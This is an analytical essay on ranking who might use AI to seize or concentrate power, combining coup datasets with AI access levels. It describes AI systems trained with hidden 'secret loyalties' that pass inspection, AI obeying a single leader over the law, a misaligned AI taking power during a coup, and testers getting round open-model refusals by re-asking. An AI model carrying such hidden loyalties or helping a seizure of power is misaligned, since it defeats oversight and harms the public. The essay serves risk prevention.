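# Means, motive and opportunity: ranking who might use AI to concentrate power

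## What is being ranked, and the three tests

AI power concentration occurs when a small group uses AI to gain control over decisions that many people or institutions now share. Its most abrupt form is the AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group illegitimately seizes a state, using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. No one has yet carried out such a coup, but people who want to prevent one still have to decide whom to guard against. The candidates are very different from one another: heads of AI companies, presidents and prime ministers, generals, ruling parties, and a few insiders acting together.

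Criminal investigation offers three tests for comparing actors who might use AI to concentrate power. Means are what an actor already controls that would help it take or keep power, such as AI systems, force, money, legal authority and channels to the public. Motive is an actor's willingness to take power illegitimately, whether from ambition, ideology, fear or a belief that it would rule well. Opportunity consists of conditions outside the actor that lower resistance to a seizure of power, such as a crisis, secrecy or weak courts.

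### Why rulers have needed helpers

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to patrol the streets, collect taxes and run power stations, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, treats this reluctance to cooperate as a crucial check on power. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The check also operates after a seizure of power. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson recalled a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed.

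A group with a large AI workforce could attempt an undertaking the size of the Manhattan Project without having to convince so many people that its aim was acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10^23 computing operations per second by 2030, and estimates of what a human brain performs run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI needed no more computation than a brain does, the company could run roughly a million to ten billion human-equivalent workers. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs, but even a million workers would be a large staff for one person to direct.

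The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, along with robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues described these capabilities as far beyond the systems of the time.

Such AI could help with either of the two usual kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to displace the government, normally within hours or days. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power, often over years and partly by legal steps, so observers disagree about when the old order ended. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but had become an authoritarian state by 2020, according to most observers.

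### Three ways AI could raise the risk

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one leader or a small group. It can arise without a plot. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably argue that military robots should follow his orders. If the designers train the robots to obey both the law and the commander, without specifying which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. The same can happen if AI systems that replace civil servants prioritize presidential directives, or if an AI company's systems follow any instruction that is not clearly illegal. War or the threat of war makes all of this more likely because armies then deploy AI in a hurry.

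A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system behaves correctly under inspection but serves that person or group when the time comes. Davidson and colleagues describe how it could spread. A chief executive orders an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, that generation does the same to the one after it, and eventually loyal systems run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, though in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson told AXRP that the plotter would also have to worry about someone testing a stored copy years later with better methods. He added that an automated army would contain hundreds of different systems, and that making all of them secretly loyal to one person might be too hard.

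Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. The number of leading projects could shrink as costs rise or as a government merges them, and within each project the best models could replace the staff who now use them. Exclusive access can be dangerous even before the army or the ministries adopt AI, whereas singular and secret loyalties are dangerous mainly afterwards. A group with exclusive access could design weapons in secret, break into other people's systems, or plan its political strategy better than its opponents can. 80,000 Hours notes that the gap might never open, because laggards may catch up and commercial competition may keep strong models available to ordinary people.

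The three can strengthen one another. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys him openly can order it to plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. All of this is reasoning about mechanisms. The claims about human refusal have good historical support, but there is much less evidence for the claims about AI systems, since they do not yet do the relevant jobs.

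### From a known crime to an act not yet committed

In *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, Rossmo (2021) describes how detectives gather evidence from a crime, generate suspects, put them in order of priority and then assess the most likely ones. The three tests are part of that assessment, which considers motive (why), means (what and how) and opportunity (where and when). Passing all three does not prove guilt in court, where the prosecution needs a witness, a confession or physical evidence.

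A forecaster can't assume that exactly one actor will try to use AI to concentrate power. Perhaps nobody will, or two actors will in the same decade. Evidence that a general is less of a threat is therefore little help in judging the head of an AI company. A detective, by contrast, knows that somebody committed the crime, so clearing one suspect throws more suspicion on the rest.

This changes the conclusion that the same evidence supports. Rossmo uses Bayes' theorem, in which the odds of guilt after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by the chance if the suspect is innocent. Suppose that one of ten people committed a murder, and that some finding is nine times as probable if a particular one of them did it. Odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, an even chance. Now take a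 class of officials of whom one in a thousand will ever attempt a coup, and apply a finding of the same strength to one of them. Odds of 1 to 999 become 9 to 999, just under 1%, so the official will still very probably never attempt a coup. (Both sets of numbers are invented.)

The bottom half of the ratio, which measures how likely the evidence is if the person is innocent, needs particular attention. Rossmo imagines a witness who describes a burglar as a white man in a black T-shirt and jeans. Fitting that description is weak evidence against a man, because so many innocent men fit it too. A match would be much stronger evidence if the witness had described a purple Berlin Philharmonic T-shirt and a Sasquatch tattoo. Ambition in a head of government is similarly weak evidence of an intent to concentrate power, because nearly all heads of government are ambitious and most leave office when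 their term ends.

Opportunity is also harder for a forecaster to judge than for a detective, because it depends on a guess about future conditions rather than a past fact that an alibi can settle. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* says that analysts can measure the conditions that raise the risk of a coup, but cannot tell its exact timing. Motive can change too. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some leaders might consider seizing power only once a clear chance appears, so a leader who scores low on motive now may score higher if an opportunity arises.

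The person at the top of a forecast has done nothing, so the ranking cannot justify treating anyone as a culprit. It can justify precautions that bind whoever holds the post, such as audits of AI systems or divided command over military ones.

### What to settle before scoring

Rossmo traces a number of wrongful convictions to detectives who shifted their focus from the evidence to a suspect too early. An analyst makes much the same mistake by starting with a disliked billionaire or president and then picking the outcome and time frame that make that person look worst. The analyst should therefore make four choices before naming anyone.

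A ranking depends partly on which outcome is being considered. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the results it favours even when others resist. They divide the extreme case into three parts: AI enables the actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An analyst may be interested in all of this or only part of it. Seizing one state, dominating several states and entrenching a regime that already rules are different outcomes. 80,000 Hours points out that an actor that seizes one government may still be far from controlling all the important decisions, since no single institution makes them all today. Dominating other states may not require a coup in any of them. *Preparing for the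 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how, if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when every country follows the same growth path.

The ranking depends on which outcome is being considered. On the podcast, Davidson said he thought countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, were most at risk of an executive coup, because their rulers have already completed half the steps. But a coup in a weak country matters much less for who controls the world in the very long run, and he called the United States the most important case. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers who might tamper with AI systems and judges nation-states the most likely, while Davidson and colleagues consider who might stage a coup and point to leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

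The analyst must also choose whether to rank people, offices, organisations or coalitions, and the tests favour different choices. Motives belong to people, but many means belong to an office or organisation and pass to the next holder. A score for "the presidency" has to average over everyone who might plausibly hold it during the period, whereas a score for the present president expires when he leaves office. A score for "the company" is hard to interpret unless the analyst says whose motive it records. Coalitions are harder still, because the analyst must decide who would have to join. Davidson suggested that the ideal plot inside an AI company would unite the team that shapes a model's goals with the team that tests for hidden ones, although the first team could act alone if it could read the second team's code. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post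 about Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability, argues that the smallest coalition able to cause targeted political disruption will shrink considerably as such capabilities spread. If that is right, a list of only famous individuals will become outdated. Whatever the unit, the ranking should not count one actor as three separate dangers by listing them as a person, as the head of a company and as half of a coalition.

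Actors can be ranked by their chance of attempting to take power, their chance of taking it, or the expected harm. The chance of taking power is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. For example, a general might have a 10% chance of trying and a 20% chance of succeeding if he does, while a president has a 3% chance of trying and an 80% chance of succeeding. The general is more likely to try, but the president is more likely to take power (2.4% against 2%). Expected harm also takes into account the damage a successful seizure would do, so an unlikely actor in a powerful country can rank above a likely one in a weak country. The right choice depends on the purpose. A security service that wants early warning may care most about attempts, while a legislature deciding which powers to divide has more use for expected harm.

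Last, an estimate has to state what it is conditional on. When AXRP asked Davidson for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said 10% and called the number very made up. He thought several background conditions were fairly likely, including that very few companies would be building superintelligent AI and that there would be few effective checks on their chief executives. He gave perhaps 40% each to two further steps, that a key executive decides to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and that the scheme works. Multiplying those two gives 16%, and some doubt about the background conditions lowers the figure towards 10%. He then wondered whether to add the route through a head of state, which would raise it. Someone who assumes that the executive has already decided to act should use 40% instead of 10%. The two figures are consistent, but a reader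 who sees them without their conditions will think the forecasters disagree.

Conditions that are easy to leave unstated include the date, the level of AI, whether armies have automated and whether AI reliably does what its controllers want. The importance of the last is easy to underestimate. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup must trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily have humans oversee it, since most humans would oppose the plan, and that the attempt would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts power concentration scenarios by three questions that help in stating these conditions: whether some actor intends the outcome, whether that actor has authority to use the AI for this purpose, and whether the AI acts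 on its own or waits for human approval.

### Keeping means and opportunity apart

Political scientists who study coups often use two headings rather than the three of means, motive and opportunity. LSE describes them as disposition, meaning whether actors want power, and opportunity, meaning whether they can take it, and puts control of institutions and organisational capacity under opportunity. This is sensible with two headings, but doing the same in a scheme with three can count a president's office twice, as both means and opportunity.

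A simple rule prevents this by putting each fact in one column only. Anything the actor can set in motion by its own order, signature, payment or password counts as means, and anything it has to find already in place counts as opportunity. The legal power to declare an emergency is therefore means, as is a chief executive's authority to lock colleagues out of a model. The war that makes the declaration believable is opportunity, and so is the absence of any law requiring disclosure. Courts can be either. Judges who take instructions from the president are part of his means, while judges too slow or too poorly protected to stop anybody are an opportunity for every candidate.

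Means and opportunity are harder to separate when an actor can manufacture a crisis. In one hypothetical scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state has his AI systems carry out a cyberattack, blames a foreign country and invokes emergency powers. His ability to do this counts as means from the start, but the emergency counts as opportunity only once it exists.

An illustrative three-level scale is enough for scoring, with low at 0.2, middle at 0.5 and high at 0.8. An actor with low means lacks most of what the chosen outcome requires. An actor with middle means has important parts of it but depends on others for at least one essential thing, and an actor with high means could supply nearly everything itself. Motive and opportunity use the same three levels, ranging from little sign of the factor to strong and repeated signs. The scores are not probabilities, so 0.8 for motive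 does not mean an 80% chance of an attempt. The scale stops short of 0 and 1 because the evidence almost never justifies calling a factor wholly absent or complete. Where there is hardly any evidence, the score is 0.5 with a note saying so, so that readers can distinguish an unknown actor from a well-studied moderate one.

Two hypothetical candidates show how much the ranking depends on the outcome. The ruler of a small autocracy commands its army and police and appoints its judges, but rents his AI from a foreign supplier that could cut him off. The chief executive of the leading AI company, in a large democracy, controls the world's strongest AI systems but has no troops. Both score 0.5 for motive and 0.5 for opportunity.

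| Outcome | Ruler's means | Chief executive's means | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete control of the actor's own state | 0.8 | 0.5 | Ruler |
| Domination of several states | 0.2 | 0.5 | Chief executive |

Because the other two scores are tied, any sensible way of combining the three gives the same order. Neither man's character or resources change between the two rows. In practice, the opportunity scores would also change, because foreign armies resist a ruler who tries to dominate several states but seldom stop one from eliminating his own parliament.

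## What coup research says about who tries and who succeeds

In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), Samuel Finer explained military intervention in politics in terms of disposition and opportunity, two headings that coup researchers still use. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, summarise his conditions for a real opportunity as either a government that depends on its armed forces to an extraordinary degree or a military that is much more popular than civilian rule. Because Finer was writing about armies, he could assume that his subjects had weapons. That assumption doesn't hold for a ranking that includes company executives as well as generals, which is one reason to score means separately.

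The political scientist Jonathan Powell divides the causes of coups into soldiers' willingness to attempt one and their ability to carry it out. Rulers try to reduce both, a practice known as coup-proofing. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, reduced ability by multiplying special units and security agencies, often with identical duties, so that plotters would have to win over or defeat several rival forces at once (Powell 2014, *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*). Rulers can also reduce willingness by giving the armed forces more money.

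Both methods have drawbacks. Forces that distrust each other and never train together fight badly. Zaire's air force, for example, once accidentally bombed its own ground troops. Generous funding may make soldiers less inclined to rebel, but it also makes them better able to. Powell's 2012 article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* therefore treats attempts and outcomes as separate questions. His dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), covers 1961 to 2008 and uses separate statistical models for each. He found that coup-proofing prevents coups, but that authoritarian rulers who faced a high risk of a coup and had heavily divided their forces were more likely to face an insurgency.

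### How researchers count coups

Most recent work relies on a dataset that Powell built with Clayton Thyne. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, they define a coup attempt as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting chief executive. Civilians in government qualify, such as Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A list restricted to soldiers would leave out failures like his and make coups look more successful than they are.

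Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, the 1991 Moscow coup failed, because the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered judging success by whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but coup leaders almost always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom, and nobody can reliably tell what they really wanted.

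Powell and Thyne are still updating the dataset. They added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu, 2024) has the most recent full tally, based on data downloaded in May 2024. It lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. The period covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there was roughly one attempt for every 25 country-years.

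The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another registry, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% if each conspiracy counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses them and because governments invent them to justify repression.

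The frequency of coup attempts also varies by period. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Coups are less frequent these days, but more likely to succeed* (2016) quotes Powell and Thyne's finding that attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then declined, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Coups have since become more common again in Africa, where International IDEA's *Africa and Western Asia* counts nine countries with military takeovers since 2020. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a failed attempt in Benin, all within eight weeks.

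Soldiers lead most coups. In *Coup leaders*, a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found that high-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders and that civilians led only a small number of coups.

### What makes an attempt more likely

By 2016 researchers had proposed about a hundred causes of coups without agreeing on a standard explanation. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, tested 66 of them on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Their method, extreme bounds analysis, repeats a regression with many different sets of control variables to see whether a factor keeps its apparent effect. They included seven common variables in every regression and tested each of the other 59 with every possible set of up to three of the rest, which took more than three million regressions. They called a factor robust if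 more than 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

Only eight of the 59 factors passed in the models that allowed for fixed differences between regions. Attempts were more common where there were government crises, purges, general strikes, political violence or state repression, and where property rights were insecure, few neighbouring countries were democratic or the population was growing slowly. The population result surprised the researchers, who had no good explanation for it. Only government crises would have passed a stricter 95% test. Among the seven common variables, slow economic growth and a history of coups passed, while income and democracy did not. No characteristic of the military passed, including its size, budget and division into rival organisations.

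That last finding seems to conflict with Powell's evidence that coup-proofing works. One possible reason is that frightened rulers do the most coup-proofing. The best-protected governments would then often be the most endangered too, and a simple correlation between protection and coups would be near zero. Gassebner and colleagues also warn that their test is very demanding, so a factor that fails it may still matter, and that the factors that pass are correlated with coups but may not cause them.

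The LSE project, by a group of master's students, gives the military much more weight. Using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, the students found that military influence in government was the strongest predictor of a coup. It contributed more than six times as much to their predictions as the next variable, but this does not mean that a politically powerful army makes a coup six times as likely. The larger test, by Gassebner and colleagues, did include whether the chief executive was an officer, but most of its military variables measured troops, money and organisation, which an army can have plenty of without having any say in government. The two results are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear.

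Both teams found that coups are more likely in countries that have had them before. In the LSE analysis, a coup in the previous five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. Gassebner and colleagues suggest that would-be plotters learn from a recent coup that enough people will join one.

The students found that stronger judicial constraints on the executive went with a higher risk of a coup, which complicates any score for opportunity. They suggest this may be because ruling groups in some countries use the courts as a weapon. Another possible explanation is that a court that can stop a president from exceeding his powers may not be able to stop a colonel from arresting the president. An analyst who scores weak courts as an opportunity should check that the courts in question could restrain the actor being scored.

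The frequency of coups also varies by type of regime. Zhu reports that military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years but more than 22% of coups. Regimes built around one strongman account for 13% of country-years and 23% of coups, while regimes run by a dominant party account for 22.6% of country-years and 16.7% of coups. Officers in a junta share power without trusting one another, whereas an established party usually has rules about who takes over next. These figures cover coups against each kind of government, so they are little help in judging how readily a ruling party would use AI to tighten its own hold.

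### Why attempts and successes need separate models

Coup attempts succeed about half the time because plotters choose when to act. They weigh what they would gain against the risk of prison, exile or death, and most people who expect to fail never try. The recorded attempts therefore come from plotters who thought their chances were unusually good, or who were unusually desperate. A general picked at random and forced to attempt a coup would probably have a far lower chance of success.

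Selection also distorts comparisons among the people who do try. Troops matter a great deal, but mainly because they affect who dares to attempt a coup. A colonel with 200 men will usually stay in barracks, but he may act if the commander of the presidential guard has privately promised to stand aside. A general with 20,000 men needs no such promise. A researcher who looks only at attempts, and doesn't know about the promise, may find that small forces succeed nearly as often as large ones and wrongly conclude that troops hardly matter.

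A factor can even push the two stages in opposite directions, as Powell expected military funding to do. Suppose that a badly funded army has a 5% chance of attempting a coup in a given year and a 40% chance of succeeding if it does, and that more money changes these figures to 2% and 60%. The chance of a successful coup falls from 2% to 1.2%. Someone who studied only attempts would conclude that the money had helped the plotters, and someone who studied only how often attempts occur would overstate how much safer the government had become. (The numbers are invented.)

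Zhu proposes that plotters act only when they have at least an even chance of success, and cites the overall success rate of 49.9% as partial support. This support is weak, because the average would also be near 50% if half the plotters had a 20% chance and half had an 80% chance. The threshold depends on Zhu's assumption that the gain from success and the loss from failure are about equal, and he allows that people who act to save themselves may accept worse odds. He gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his military command.

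The most important consequence for a ranking is that a lack of past attempts is weak evidence that an actor has no motive, because the actor may never have had a chance.

### Sitting leaders, and coups in democracies

Powell and Thyne removed 52 events from their list of candidate coups because they were self-coups, or autocoups, in which leaders seize more power for themselves. These are the sudden form of executive coup, and excluding them makes sense in a study of how leaders lose office. But it makes the dataset unsuitable for comparing generals with presidents, since it includes many coups by generals and none by presidents who overthrew their own constitutions.

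*Incumbent takeovers*, a 2023 article, introduces a dataset of 495 cases in which 279 leaders in 132 countries expanded their power between 1918 and 2019. That is nearly five a year, compared with a little over three successful coups a year since 1950 in Zhu's tally. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the takeovers include dictators tightening control over regimes they already ran. Zhu also built an autocoup dataset for his thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. In it, he writes that autocoups are about as common as classical coups in Africa, and that they are frequent and often successful in post-communist states.

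Ordinary coups are less common in democracies. Timoneda, citing a dataset called Colpus, reports that nearly three-quarters of attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships, while the LSE students report that over 90% of coups took place in non-democracies. Much of the gap may come from how each source classifies countries that hold rigged elections. The students count these countries as non-democracies and consider them especially vulnerable. If Timoneda's share holds for Zhu's 491 attempts, about 130 have been against democracies since 1950, which is less than two a year worldwide. If the students' share holds, there have been fewer than 50.

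There is no equally simple rate for executive coups in democracies, because the total of 495 mixes democracies with dictatorships. However, *Incumbent takeovers* cites several scholars who see a rising number of democracies undermined by their own leaders. In an established democracy, the head of government should therefore get a higher starting estimate than any general, although self-coups tend to fail when the military refuses to support them.

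Models built on ordinary coups also miss this kind of danger. The LSE model gave no warning of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 or the storming of government buildings in Brazil two years later. Its developers explain that it measures conditions such as military influence and regime type, and cannot detect a crisis that grows out of political rhetoric and eroding electoral norms.

### How far the record applies to AI

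Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if people within the state, such as officials or officers, lead it, so their data would exclude a company leader who used AI to overthrow a government from outside. The absence of executives from the data is therefore no evidence that they are harmless. Analysts can base an estimate for an army on how often armies in similar countries have attempted coups, but they have no such historical frequency for executives and must rely on arguments about means and motive.

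The rarity of coups in rich democracies is better evidence, though it has limits. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a chance of up to about 3/*n* in each. If 30 rich democracies each went 70 years without a successful coup, that would be 2,100 country-years, and the chance for any one country could still be up to about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% a decade. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is far higher than this record would support, even over 30 years. Nearly all of his figure must come from the claim that AI changes the situation. Someone who rejects that claim has good reason to put the risk much lower.

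Wealth and democracy also should not be treated as protection in themselves, because neither passed Gassebner and colleagues' test once the models included growth, past coups and political turmoil. Rich democracies may be safe largely because they have few government crises and no recent coups to imitate. If so, a rich democracy that began to suffer repeated crises and purges would lose part of its protection, even if it stayed rich and kept holding elections.

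The role of followers is the hardest part of coup research to apply to AI. Every plotter in these datasets needed other people to join in or at least stay out of the way. Böhmelt and colleagues quote a Brazilian general, a key figure in several coup attempts in the 1960s, who said that activists are always a minority among officers and have to convince the great majority. They also describe the failed coup in Burkina Faso in September 2015, when the presidential guard seized power and crowds protested. Four days later, leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore the government.

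Several findings depend on this need for followers. Rival security forces deter plotters because each force is unsure what the others will do. A recent coup encourages plotters because it shows that people will join. Mass protest can stop a coup because soldiers see it and change sides. If AI systems took over enough of the soldiers' work, all three effects could weaken. Government crises would probably remain dangerous because they also give a leader a pretext for emergency powers and distract opponents.

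## Scoring means: access to the strongest AI systems

An actor's means now include AI as well as force, money and legal authority. "Access to frontier AI" (the most capable systems) can mean anything from asking a chatbot questions to deciding how the next model will behave.

An actor's access can be ranked on five levels, from lowest to highest: using a public model, using a restricted model, running a copy on its own computers, using an unreleased internal model without usage limits, and deciding what the next model learns to do. The higher the level, the fewer outsiders can refuse the actor's requests, monitor its use or cut off its access.

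### Public and restricted models

Anyone who can pay can use a public model, including the opponents of someone trying to concentrate power. The company running the model decides which requests it refuses and can close a user's account. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public model Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its help in risky areas such as cybersecurity. A public user therefore gets nearly all of the model's capability for legal research, but much less help with breaking into a ministry's network.

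Public access can also end in an evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a government letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer. DW reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

Companies give restricted models only to users they have approved. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and offered it through a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.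 It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

A Glasswing partner had capabilities that the public lacked, but it used them on Anthropic's terms. By default, Anthropic still keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

Partner lists, the most obvious evidence for this level, can be incomplete. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited a source who said the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was one of the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. Restricted access also gives less of an advantage than it did in April, because more people have it. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers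 of access.

### Running a private copy

Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can then no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, and that users can often remove its safeguards. The institute's testers met little resistance. The model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got round this by asking again.

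Open models offer this freedom but are weaker than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the best open models and looked for when a public closed model first matched each one. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking than they do in general. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Analysts should use these longer lags, rather than Raschka's general one, when judging someone who would need to break into government systems.

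AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model at hacking, kept pace with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would probably have been harder to attack. Each attempt cost about $46, so a small group's main obstacle is the model's skill.

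A private copy therefore ranks above a restricted model for independence but below it for strength. Actors can use both, with a strong public model for innocent-looking work and a private copy for requests a company would refuse. A thief who stole the weights of a closed model would get the same independence without having to use an older or weaker system. Large-scale use leaves evidence in purchases of chips and electricity, but a small group running a downloaded model may leave almost none.

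### Copying a model through its answers

An actor with only public access to a strong model can also use that access to improve its own model. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

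The accusation comes from a rival government, but Chinese documents give it some support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

Distillation should shorten a lead but may not end it. Competitors can't start copying a stronger model until they can query it, and they then need time to train their own. A company can therefore make its lead harder to close by keeping its best systems to itself.

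### Unreleased models, and control of the next one

Staff at AI companies use new models before the public does, often months earlier. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that employees could also use "helpful-only" versions with few safety guardrails. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described a system that Anthropic had no plans to sell but that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data.

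By November the gap appeared to be larger. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, but there is also public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

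This evidence doesn't show how many months the lead is. Anthropic described Model 2 as a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and a mathematical proof is an uncertain guide to skill at hacking or political strategy. Still, scoring companies by their public models is a serious error. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model for two months before releasing it, an open model 93 days behind the public version is about five months behind the company. If the company never releases the model, the published lag doesn't include it.

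Access to an internal model makes an actor more capable now, but only control over training lets them shape the future systems that other people will use. Someone at this level can choose which skills to strengthen and what the model should refuse. They might also plant a secret loyalty in a system that ministries and armies later adopt.

The best evidence of who controls training is a company's internal procedure, which shows who approves the goals of a training run, who can change the data or code without a second person's agreement, and who can read the results of safety tests. Job titles are a poor substitute because a chief executive may have formal authority over training but need a dozen engineers to carry out an unusual order, while one of those engineers may be able to make a small change unnoticed.

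### Why the lead matters more than the level

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. The advantage a group gets from a model that can find such a flaw depends on who else has the model. A group with sole access can attack every machine that has the flaw, but if the maintainers have the same model, they can find the flaw and repair it.

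Davidson made the same point about executive coups in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, telling Filan that strong AI gives the leader a large strategic advantage if he can also deny it to his opponents.

A lead of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when AI is improving faster. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months lets the leader's model handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months and that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months. That gives a ratio of 1.74, so when the closed model can handle a ten-hour task, the open one can handle a task of a little under six hours. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would give a ratio of about 21, and the open model would manage less than half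 an hour. Davidson and colleagues expect gaps of this kind once AI speeds up AI research.

A long lead in AI is of little use if even the best model can't help anyone take power. Attackers may also have an advantage when defenders have equally good AI, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't repaired. And a ruler who wants to replace soldiers or officials mainly needs AI good enough to do their jobs, which will free him from depending on them even if every foreign government has the same system. The lead matters most for defeating opponents who have AI of their own, and the analyst should measure it against those opponents.

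### Who inside the organisation has the access

Another common error is to score a whole company when only a few of its people can use the strongest model. The June order barred foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so two people on the same team could have had different legal rights to use a model they had both helped to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow for ordinary reasons. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to let fewer employees use them at full strength. A chief executive might then demand an exemption from these limits and from monitoring, citing productivity or legal caution. Heads of state and military leaders could make similar demands for national security. Access would narrow further if AI replaced human researchers.

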